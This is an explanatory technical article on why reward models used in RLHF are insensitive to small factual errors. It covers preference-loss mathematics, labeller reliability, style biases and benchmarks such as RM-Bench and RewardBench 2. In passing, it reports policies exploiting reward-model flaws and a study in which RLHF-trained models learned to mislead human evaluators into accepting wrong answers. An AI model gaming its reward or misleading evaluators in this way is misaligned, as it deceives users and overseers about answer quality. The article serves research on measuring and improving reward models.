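# Training reward models to be sensitive to small changes in factual quality

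## How reward models learn from comparisons and why they miss small factual errors

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number that approximates a human judgement of the response's quality. Most reward models are language models with a different final layer. Developers use these scores to train other language models and to choose among candidate answers, so if an error doesn't change the score, the reward model does little to prevent it in the finished system.

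Small factual mistakes are often errors of this kind. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box with a radioactive atom is both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model named URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to the correct answer, which presents the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to a copy that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", which is wrong because entanglement concerns linked particles and the cat does not illustrate it. A third answer repeated the error, added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and got the highest score, 4.66.

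Such scores are usually interpreted with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Between the correct answer and its one-word corruption, the gap is 0.01, so the probability that a person prefers the correct answer is 0.5025, or almost even. Against the longer wrong answer, the gap is −0.18 and the probability falls to about 0.455. A particular model's scores may not be calibrated to this scale, but the longer wrong answer ranks above the correct one on any scale.

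Factual sensitivity is how reliably, and by how much, a reward model's score falls when someone makes a fact in the response wrong and changes nothing else. Reward models often lack it, which has a lot to do with how they learn.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on answers that people wrote. They then show labellers two responses to the same prompt and record which one the labeller prefers. Each record is a preference pair, with a chosen and a rejected response. Comparisons are popular because picking the better of two answers is far easier than writing an ideal one. To build the reward model, developers replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with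 a "reward head". The reward head maps the network's internal summary of the prompt and response (a list of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA) to a single score. Training on the preference pairs teaches the reward model to score chosen responses above rejected ones.

The language model that learns from these scores is the policy. In the classic version an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) moves it in small steps towards high-scoring responses, under the objective

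maximise: average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has drifted from that of the fine-tuned model it started as. The constant τ sets how strongly this drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy tends to drift far from the starting model and exploit the reward model's mistakes.

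The exact solution to this objective is a policy that multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/τ) and rescales. With τ = 0.1, chosen for illustration, the cat scores would raise the odds of the correct answer against its one-word corruption by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.1. They would raise the odds of the long wrong answer against the correct one by a factor of e^1.8, or about 6. Training would therefore leave the factual error almost as common as before and make the padding much more common.

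Best-of-n is a simpler way to use the same scores. The developer samples n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Given the three cat answers, it returns the long wrong one. Only the order of the scores matters in best-of-n, so a gap of 0.01 in the right direction is enough to pick the correct answer over a nearly identical wrong one. Under PPO, a gap that small does almost nothing. A factually sensitive reward model therefore has to get both the direction and the size of the gap right. Pushing either method far enough can raise the score while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

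Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the variant with no separate reward model. It turns the exact solution around and writes the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, β is the same constant as τ, and Z(x) is a normalising term that depends only on the prompt x. Since preferences depend on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, and the developer can train the policy directly on preference pairs, using the log-ratio as the score. A DPO policy can therefore also serve as a reward model. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared DPO models with ordinary scoring models on four preference datasets and found the DPO models 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate on all four. The advantage disappeared when they left out the reference model. Even the best DPO model was only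 62.1% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. DPO uses the same loss function as ordinary reward models, so it shares most of the difficulties described below.

### What counts as factual quality

The cat example has one wrong word in one sentence, but longer responses need a way to count factual errors. The common approach splits a response into atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information and can be checked separately. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives the usual definitions. Factual precision is the share of a response's atomic claims that a knowledge source, such as Wikipedia or a search engine, supports. Recall up to K is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of factual precision and recall up to K.

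Precision alone rewards saying very little. A response with four claims, all correct, has a precision of 1. With K set at 10, its recall is 0.4 and its F1@K is 0.57. A response with twelve claims, ten of them correct, has a precision of 0.83, a recall of 1 and an F1@K of 0.91. Whether the second response is better depends on what the two errors are, which neither formula takes into account. A wrong middle initial lowers both scores as much as a wrong drug dose. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes metrics that focus on errors in the important claims, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights each missing fact by its importance.

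Factual quality has at least three parts: the share of claims that are right, the severity of the wrong ones, and what the response leaves out. Work on small factual changes deals mainly with the first two. Its basic tool is the minimal factual pair, two responses that match in length, style and structure and differ only in whether some facts are right. Omissions don't fit this format well, because deleting a fact shortens the response unless the writer adds something else.

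### How hard each pair pushes

To train a reward model on preference pairs, developers minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Write d for the difference r_chosen − r_rejected. The loss is large when d is negative, 0.69 when d is zero, and close to zero once d is a few points. Its gradient, the quantity that determines how training adjusts the network, is

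gradient = −(1 − σ(d)) × (gradient of r_chosen − gradient of r_rejected)

The first factor acts as a weight on the pair. Suppose the chosen response is accurate, well organised and thorough, while the rejected one is scrappy and gets a date wrong. If the reward model already separates them by 3 points on style alone, σ(d) is 0.953 and the weight is about 0.05. The wrong date then adds almost nothing to the update, because style already accounts for the label. A pair that the reward model does not yet separate has d = 0 and a weight of 0.5, ten times as large. This is the basic reason a large preference dataset can contain thousands of factual errors in its rejected responses and still leave the reward model fairly insensitive to them.

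The second factor determines which features of the text the update changes. It is easiest to follow when the reward is linear, r = η · φ, where φ is a list of features of the response and η is a list of weights. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that the difference in reward is then η · (φ_chosen − φ_rejected), and fitting the model amounts to logistic regression on feature differences. Take three features: length in hundreds of words, whether the response has a list, and whether its key fact is right. If the chosen response has values (3, 1, 1) and the rejected one (1, 0, 0), the difference is (2, 1, 1), and the update raises the weight on length twice as much as the weight on correctness. For a minimal factual pair, the values might be (3, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 0). Length and lists then cancel, leaving a difference of (0, 0, 1), so the update raises only the weight on correctness.

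If a reward model has already learned from other data to give length a large weight, a minimal factual pair does not change the weight, because length cancels out of the comparison. Reducing that weight requires pairs in which the responses differ in length and the label does not favor the longer one.

In a real reward model the cancellation is only approximate, because a neural network computes φ and its representation of each word depends on the words around it. Swapping "superposition" for "entanglement" changes the representation of everything that comes after, including the final representation from which the reward head computes the score. Training also adjusts the network that produces φ, so the shared words pass through slightly different computations in the two responses and their contributions do not cancel exactly. Besides making the statement false, "entanglement" differs from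 "superposition" in how often it appears and which words it usually appears with. If the wrong words in a dataset tend to be rarer or odder than the right ones, the reward model can learn to penalise oddness.

The second factor in the gradient complicates the comparison of 0.5 with 0.05. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that this factor grows with the distance between the network's representations of the two responses. Near-identical responses have near-identical representations, so their gradients nearly cancel and the pair gets a weak update even when the reward model ranks it wrongly. With the prediction error held roughly fixed, the size of the update still rose steadily with this distance. Pairs from the reasoning category of RewardBench, a test set for reward models, had both the smallest distances and the smallest updates. Many of those pairs set correct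 code against code with a subtle bug, which is about as close to a minimal factual pair as maths and programming get. This is consistent with the linear model, where the information a comparison supplies is proportional to σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) times the square of the feature difference. For a minimal pair the first term is large but the second is small, so the update is in the right direction but weak.

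Xie and colleagues compensate for weak updates by dividing each pair's loss by its representation distance, relative to a running average. Across two base models and two datasets, accuracy on the reasoning category rose by 3 to 8 points. On the factuality questions of RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 32.5% for the one model they tested. This much smaller gain suggests that weak updates explain more of the trouble with code and mathematics than with facts.

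### Labellers who miss errors

A reward model also needs labels that reflect factual accuracy, and often they do so only weakly. Suppose labellers comparing a certain kind of minimal factual pair pick the correct response with probability p. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the score gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), no matter how much more data of the same kind is collected. This ideal gap is 2.2 points if labellers are right nine times in ten, 1.1 if they are right three times in four, and zero if they never notice the error.

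In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 crowdworkers, who could use the web, to fact-check single sentences from a set of 1,918 taken from responses by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 80.6%. These workers knew that their only task was to judge accuracy. A labeller comparing two full responses for overall quality has many more claims to consider and no instruction to look any of them up, so labellers producing ordinary preference data probably judge facts less accurately, though the experiment did not measure this.

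Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what such overall judgements reflect. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 model outputs for ten kinds of error, while a different group rated the quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5 using their own criteria. A regression of the ratings on the errors showed that refusing to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The error markings were also unreliable. Workers reported more factual errors in responses that the researchers had deliberately attached to the wrong prompt, although being off topic does not make a statement less true. A bad general impression of a response had evidently influenced the workers' fact-checking.

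In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write either assertively or cautiously, then compared the crowdworkers' markings with their own careful ones. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive text. The correlation between assertiveness and perceived quality was 0.68. The researchers concede that the direction of causation is unclear, since good answers may simply sound more assertive. This makes little difference to a reward model, because an assertive tone is correlated with the label either way.

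Labellers can teach a reward model to favour length without intending to. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 participants said what they wanted from AI responses and then rated 29,347 of them. Participants gave factuality an average importance of 88.7 out of 100, just behind helpfulness. Yet among responses to the same prompt, length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature analysed, and each additional standard deviation of length was associated with 5.6 more points out of 100. Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual. The analysis did not check accuracy, so some of them may have been. But if labellers who value facts treat length as a sign of them, a reward model will learn from their labels to favour length.

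A policy can then exploit this gap. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared question-answering models trained with an ordinary, imperfect reward to models trained with an oracle that rewarded only correct answers. The oracle reward increased correctness, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. With the imperfect reward, approval rose much more, as did the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers.

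### Pairs that differ in many ways at once

Even perfect labellers would not solve the problem if the pairs were uninformative. Liu, Shi and Sun reproduce a typical pair from PRISM, in which two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. The other correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added a remark about its last update and a suggestion to verify with recent sources. The participant chose the second response, which was correct but also longer, more cautious and more courteous. A reward model could predict this label from length, caution or courtesy alone, without learning anything about correctness.

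A spurious feature is a property, such as length, that correlates with the labels without making a response better. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how much reward models rely on such features by building pairs of responses that differed, as far as possible, in only one. They tested length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 queries and had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate it. Because rewriting leaves its own traces, they then had the model rewrite the exaggerated version to undo the change, and compared the two rewrites instead of using the original. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the label.

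The test covered four reward models trained on the same public collection of preference data from Skywork, and three commercial language models acting as judges. The models favoured the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, including 89.5% for structure and 60.1% for length. They disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, which the study calls miscalibration; random guessing would give about 50%. Among the reward models, miscalibration was highest for vagueness and jargon, both above 50%. It was lowest for structure, at around 15%, despite the extreme preference for lists, because the human judges liked lists too.

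The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response had a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. These preferences are modest, but a 65.5% rate, taken by itself, corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.64 points, which is sixty times the gap between the correct cat answer and its corrupted version. The reward models also favored such features more than people did. On the controlled pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

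Fine-tuning on extra pairs in which the rejected response had the exaggerated feature reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, though miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy. None of the five features is a factual error, so Bharadwaj and colleagues measured sensitivity to features that compete with factual quality, not sensitivity to factual quality itself. Vagueness is the feature most closely related to accuracy, because a response made of broad statements contains few claims that anyone could find false. A reward model that favours vagueness therefore rewards a policy for avoiding errors by saying nothing definite.

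### Facts the reward model does not know

Even when the labels are right and the pairs differ only in their facts, the reward model needs some way to tell which version is true. Unless it can look facts up, it depends on what the underlying language model learned in pretraining, and that knowledge is patchy. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) cites a finding by Kandpal and colleagues that language models do poorly on questions when their training data contained few relevant documents. Reward models built on the same language models probably have the same gaps, though this is an inference from that finding.

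Language models acting as judges are generally worse at spotting errors they cannot fix. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to repair corrupted responses without help and also judged pairs of responses to the same queries. Their judgments were less accurate on the queries where they had failed at the repair.

Such gaps can affect the policy more widely when a grader rejects correct answers than when it accepts wrong ones. Yue (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran 814 reinforcement learning experiments in which models of 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer questions from memory or abstain, with a language model as the grader. One grader wrongly rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the policy it trained refused 98% of such questions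 in a new set. Flipping only those twelve verdicts by hand in an otherwise lenient grader raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. When a grader accepted wrong answers, the damage was more localized, since the policy memorised each answer for its one question. These graders gave verdicts rather than scores, and a reward model trained on comparisons might pass on its errors differently. Still, twelve bad verdicts were enough to cause this harm, and Yue notes that overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal it.

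Gaps in a reward model's knowledge also limit what it can learn from minimal factual pairs. If the two responses differ only in the date of a treaty that the model has no information about, training can still reduce the loss, because the model can memorise the pair or use some other difference between the two dates. Neither will make it better at judging the dates of other treaties.

### Consistency in place of truth

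A reward model that cannot check a claim against the world can still check whether a response is internally consistent. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that current models mostly do this. They used mathematics problems to test reward models trained on solutions marked right or wrong, not on preference pairs. They removed the question, paired solutions with the wrong questions, changed the numbers in the question, or cut steps from the solution, and measured how much the score changed.

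Of the changes made to the question, removing it changed the reward models' scores least. In best-of-16 selection with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 67.4% with the question and 67.2% without it. With the wrong question attached, accuracy fell to 64.7%, barely above the policy's 64.4% without selection. Changing the numbers in the question also affected the scores, most of all on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. So the reward models do use the question when there is one, but they select answers almost as well without it.

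The result is less uniform than the paper's title suggests. For a weaker policy, a small Llama model, using a reward model to choose among eight solutions raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2%. When the reward model didn't see the question, accuracy rose only to 32.2%, a loss of nearly a third of the gain. Solutions also tend to repeat numbers from the question, so removing the question doesn't remove all the information in it.

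The study did not test statements about the world, so extending its results from mathematics to facts is conjecture, though the cat example shows why it is plausible. An error in a proof usually contradicts something on the page, such as a previous line or a number in the question. The sentence about entanglement is grammatical, on topic and consistent, and its only fault is that it gets wrong a fact about physics that appears in neither the prompt nor the response.

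## Measuring whether a reward model notices a small factual change

Researchers can directly test whether a reward model notices a factual error by having it score a response with and without the error. They can summarise the scores in several ways, and a reward model can do well by one measure and badly by another.

### Four measurements and their controls

For each minimal factual pair, d is the reward model's score for the correct response minus its score for the wrong one. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which d is above zero, and random guessing gives 50%. Most benchmarks report this number or a close variant because it depends only on rankings.

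The score gap is the average of d, and it is more informative than accuracy about what training with PPO will do. But reward models have no common scale, so raw gaps can't be compared between them. For example, doubling every score a model gives doubles its gap without changing any of its rankings.

A reward model's sensitivity to a factual error can be measured by dividing the score gap that the error causes by the standard deviation of the scores the model gives to a policy's normal responses to one prompt. The standard deviation has to come from a single prompt because a response's score matters only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt. A standardised gap of 0.1 means that the error moves the score by a tenth of the amount by which responses typically differ. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, divides scores by this standard deviation,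 so under GRPO the standardised gap is close to the difference the error makes to the policy's training signal.

In the last measurement, a tester starts with a correct response, makes one more fact wrong at each step, and records the score after each change. A good reward model's score keeps falling. If the score drops after the first error and then levels off, a policy would get little extra reward for fixing one mistake in a response that contains four.

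A reward model can do well on all four measurements for reasons unrelated to factual quality. If testers make every wrong response by editing a correct one, a reward model that always scores edited text lower will get perfect accuracy even if it can't detect factual errors. Each measurement therefore needs a matching test of style invariance. For accuracy, the tester repeats the comparison with the wrong response in the more attractive style. For the raw or standardised gap, the tester rewords the response without changing its facts and measures how much the score changes. For the series, the tester makes the same number of edits one by one without changing the facts, and the score should stay roughly flat.

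The numbers in this example are invented. Two reward models score the same four minimal factual pairs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on each pair | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.5, 0.9, −0.2, 1.0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 75% |
| Average gap | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Spread of ordinary scores | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Standardised gap | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Score gained by turning prose into a list | 0.8 | 0.2 |
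| Accuracy when only the wrong response has a list | 0% | 75% |
| Score with 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors | 4.0, 3.8, 3.7, 3.7 | 2.0, 1.2, 0.5, −0.1 |

Model A has perfect accuracy but would be the worse choice for almost any use. It would be better only if the candidates were nearly identical. When they differ in format, Model A rewards a list four times as much as it penalizes an error, so a policy trained on it would learn to write lists. Model B gets one pair wrong, but its scores depend mostly on the facts.

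### RM-Bench

RM-Bench, the source of the cat example, has the style control built in. It covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, and only the chat part tests facts about the world. For that part, Liu, Yao and colleagues started with prompts from AlpacaEval, a public set of chat requests, and removed 286 that did not depend on factual knowledge, leaving 519. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write a correct response to each and then insert factual errors into it. Because one model wrote both versions, a reward model cannot succeed by recognising the prose of a stronger writer, as it could in earlier benchmarks. Human annotators checked that the correct response was correct and that the wrong one contained an error. Most prompts failed at least one of these checks, and the researchers dropped them.

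GPT-4o tends to write long responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. The researchers had it strip the formatting to make a detailed plain version, then summarise that into a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three correct and three wrong responses. The results for the nine possible pairs form a 3×3 matrix, with the style of the correct response in the rows and the style of the wrong response in the columns. Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal, where the styles match. Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells where the correct response is longer or more formatted, and hard accuracy is the average of the three where the wrong response is longer or more formatted.

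Even on the diagonal, the correct and wrong responses don't always match in length. Concise chat responses average 40 tokens (word pieces) in both versions, but detailed ones average 351 tokens when correct and 406 when wrong, and the Markdown versions average 423 and 489. A reward model that scores longer responses higher is therefore at a disadvantage in two of the three "normal" cells, and the concise cell comes closest to a minimal factual pair. However, annotators checked the responses before they were restyled, and a 40-token summary of a 400-token response can easily lose the planted error.

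The 2024 results were poor. Among nearly 40 reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average, 70.1%, but its hard accuracy was 46.6%, worse than guessing. Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward, more than forty times as large, averaged 69.5%. Although it scores correctness separately from verbosity, its correctness scores clearly separated right responses from wrong ones only in the safety domain, where the difference is often simply whether the response refuses.

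The three accuracies also allow a rough estimate of how much content and style each matter. Suppose d follows a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s, and that the more attractive style adds b to a response's score. Then

normal = Φ(m/s), easy = Φ((m + b)/s), hard = Φ((m − b)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for m/s gives a content effect, and half the difference between the easy and hard values gives a style effect, b/s. The table does this for the 2024 scores and for later ones from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) and *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which tested a way of making a reward model less biased. The calculation pools four very different domains, so only large differences mean much.

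| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content effect | Style effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 0.46 | −0.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 1.64 | 0.39 |
| The same, 40M variant (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 1.87 | 0.23 |
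| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, debiased (2026) | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

The leading reward model of 2024 gave about as much weight to a more attractive style as to correctness. SOLAR favours short, plain responses, which is why its hard accuracy is higher than its easy accuracy. The two Gemma rows show that hard accuracy, often the headline number, can rise a lot when a reward model becomes less biased towards style but hardly any better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones. Debiasing raised hard accuracy by 10.2 points but normal accuracy by only 0.6.

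Scores have since risen a lot. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared about twenty systems in June 2026. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest RM-Bench average, at 92.8%. The paper's own system, in which a language model judge follows a written evaluation procedure and consults tools, reached 91.5%, and the same judge (Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B) reached 89.8% without the procedure. The comparison omits the experimental 40M variant of the Skywork model, which was trained on 40 million preference pairs and had scored 96.0% in July 2025. Apart from Qwen3.5, the general-purpose judges in the comparison date from 2024, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

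Many reward models still score poorly. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five open models in *BiasReducer* and found an average hard accuracy of 52.5%. Editing the final layer to reduce its dependence on features such as length and confidence raised the average to 60.8%.

It is hard to tell how much of this progress concerns facts. The RM-Bench average weights its four domains equally, so three quarters of it comes from mathematics, code and safety. The chat set is also small, with 129 items according to the paper's table and 183 according to its text. For a reward model that is right 70% of the time, the 95% margin of error in a single cell of the matrix is about 8 points with 129 items and 7 with 183. Averaging the nine cells narrows the margin somewhat, but less than if they were independent tests, because they all use the same prompts. In 2024 Skywork scored 69.5% on chat and Nemotron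 71.2%, a difference too small to be meaningful. SOLAR had the best chat score among the top twenty, 78.6%, although it ranked fourteenth overall. The test's design may have raised that score, since the detailed wrong answers are longer and SOLAR tends to score longer answers lower.

A benchmark for reward models is most useful if it predicts how good the trained policies will be. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested this with four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, and the policies trained from them with PPO. RM-Bench accuracy correlated with policy performance at r = 0.55 (p = 0.07), against r = 0.21 (p = 0.51) for the older RewardBench. The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, presumably four reward models in three domains. These points are not independent, but even if they were, the 95% intervals would be about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and −0.4 to 0.7 for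 RewardBench, which largely overlap. A more important limitation for factual quality is that the three domains were mathematics, code and safety. In chat, the researchers compared hard accuracy only with how much the policy's results depended on style. Reward models with higher hard accuracy tended to have less style-dependent policies, which is encouraging, but the experiment did not measure whether those policies made fewer factual errors.

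### The factuality set in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, takes a less controlled and more realistic approach. It contains 1,865 prompts in six domains, and 475 of them test factuality. The factuality prompts come from people's real conversations with chatbots and had not been published before, which lowers the risk that a reward model has already trained on them. Some responses are ordinary ones that may contain natural errors, and others come from models instructed to make subtle mistakes. Two language models independently judged whether each response was accurate. The researchers kept a response only if both gave it the same label, and they spot-checked the results.

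Each item has one accurate response and three inaccurate ones, and the reward model has to give the accurate one the highest score. Guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on this best-of-4 task looks low beside pairwise accuracy because the accurate response has to outscore three others instead of one. If the scores of accurate and inaccurate responses follow bell curves of equal width, a reward model that gets 90% of pairwise comparisons right will pick the accurate response out of four about 78% of the time. The responses are not minimal factual pairs, since they come from many different models and also differ in length and style. The set therefore tests whether a reward model can find the accurate response despite those differences. A wrong pick could mean that the reward model missed the error, or that it detected the error but gave more weight to something else.

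The highest factuality score in *Skywork-Reward-V2* is 87.9%, from the 40M variant. LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, a language model judge, follows at 87.2%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 82.7%. In Malik and colleagues' own table, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.5% on factuality, although it had the highest mathematics score. For 2026 systems, Chen, Jiang and colleagues give only the average over all six domains. Their system averaged 85.0%, compared with 86.5% for the 40M variant a year earlier. Small judges that write out their own grading criteria do much worse on factuality. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) lists two, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, at 45.3% and 43.9%.

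The main Skywork-Reward-V2 models share the same training data but differ in their base model. From the smallest Qwen3 version (0.6 billion parameters) to the largest (8 billion), the factuality score rose from 58.2% to 79.8%, while the mathematics score rose only from 71.6% to 77.0%. One would expect this if a reward model's factual sensitivity depends on the knowledge in its base model. But this is weak evidence, because the score for staying on topic also rose by 17 points, and staying on topic takes little knowledge of the world.

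RewardBench 2 also includes Ties, a set of 102 questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every right answer should beat every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong answers should be larger than the difference between the highest and lowest right answers. This comes close to combining the standardised gap and its style control in one test. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.9. It passes because its margin of 0.7 is larger than the 0.4 between the two right answers. If "green" scored 2.2, the ranking would still be correct, but the model would fail because the margin would shrink to 0.3 and the difference between the right answers would grow to 0.8. Ties can distinguish models with the same factual accuracy. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and LMUnit-llama3.1-70b both score 84.6% on factuality, but they score 81.2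 and 90.6 on Ties.

RewardBench 2 has much stronger evidence than RM-Bench that it predicts downstream results, at least for best-of-n. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses on seven tasks, and the benchmark average correlated with the results at 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive of the six domains. But most of the seven tasks test mathematics, code, reasoning or instruction following, and PopQA, the one that tests factual recall, was among the two least correlated with the benchmark. The factuality score may therefore partly measure general competence rather than factual sensitivity.

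Benchmark scores were only loosely related to the quality of policies trained with PPO. The team trained policies with 17 reward models, and those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some high-scoring reward models produced worse policies because their base model came from a different lineage than the policy. A benchmark score can therefore rule out a bad reward model for PPO but is little help in choosing among decent ones.

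### Changing one attribute at a time

Neither benchmark shows how a reward model weighs facts against the other things it responds to. To study this, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start from a comparison the reward model has already made. They ask GPT-4o to find the words in a response that bear on one attribute, then rewrite around those words to make the preferred response worse on that attribute or the other response better. They do this for 15 attributes, including correctness, verbosity and assertiveness. A rewrite that reverses the reward model's preference is a counterfactual, and one that does not is a semifactual. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons that are reversed by rewriting for that attribute.

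An advantage of this method is that it applies the same test to correctness and style on the same comparisons, which yields a profile of the reward model. It revealed a failure on a prompt about betting on dog fights, where the preferred response declined to help. When GPT-4o added incorrect information to that response, a reward model with 0.4 billion parameters gave it a higher score. This single example shows that such a failure can happen, but we can't infer from it how often it does.

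The flip rate depends on how close the two original responses' scores were, as well as on the reward model's sensitivity. If adding an error lowers a response's score by 0.5 points, the preference reverses when that response originally led by 0.3 but not when it led by 2. A dataset full of close comparisons will therefore make any reward model look more sensitive. Recording the change in score avoids this problem, and Jiang and colleagues do so when they look for representative examples. Their method, unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues' double rewriting, does not cancel the traces that rewriting leaves. reWordBench, a set of meaning-preserving rewrites, tests style invariance separately.

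### Searching for disagreements

Fixed test sets cover only the cases that their designers thought of, and developers can tune reward models to them. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search for informative cases instead. They took 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks, reworded to be harder and less familiar, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored everything, and the researchers rescaled each one's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B and responses 1 and 2, the discrepancy is

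D = |(A's score for 1 − A's score for 2) − (B's score for 1 − B's score for 2)|

If reward model A prefers response 1 by 0.4 and reward model B prefers response 2 by 0.3, their disagreement D is 0.7. For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, the researchers kept the ten cases with the largest D and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which response was better. This took 450 judgements, compared with 10,000 for judging every pair of responses. They then ranked the reward models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the outcomes, treating each reward model as a competitor. The ranking was stable over five runs. On a sample of 200 cases, Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

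Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last, agreeing with the judge in only 24.9% of its cases, even though it is one of the best reward models on both RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first with 91.6%. When two reward models prefer different responses, the judge agrees with exactly one of them, so the average must be near 50% (the ten figures average 49.9%). The percentages cover only each model's sharpest disagreements with other reward models, so a model that scores 24.9% could still be right nearly all the time elsewhere.

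Luo and colleagues see the result as a sign that fixed benchmarks overestimate robustness. It seems at least as likely that the competition may have ranked the reward models partly by how much they share the judge's preference for long, formatted answers. Accuracy was one of seven qualities listed in the judge's instructions, and depth was another. In the published example, about whether lemmings jump off cliffs, both responses correctly call the mass suicides a myth, but the judge preferred the fuller one and the Skywork model preferred the shorter. Version 0.2 of the winning model has a hard accuracy of 42.1% on RM-Bench, which suggests that it strongly favors long, formatted answers. Training on the competition's cases also did little for factual sensitivity. When Luo and colleagues trained a reward model on 4,500 of them, its RewardBench 2 average rose by 3.1 points, but its factuality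 score rose by only 1.1.

The search would work just as well on a pool of minimal factual pairs, and it would need no judge because the correct response in each pair would be known in advance. It would still find only cases on which reward models disagree, a limit that matters more for facts than for style. It would never find an error that all the models miss, and reward models built on similar language models probably miss many of the same facts.

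### What accuracy hides

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between two responses' scores. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, criticises RewardBench 2 and similar benchmarks for reporting how often the best response scores highest while ignoring whether score differences match differences in quality. The Ties set is a partial exception. Gehrmann suspects that ignoring score differences helps explain why benchmark scores predict training results so poorly. This explanation is plausible but untested.

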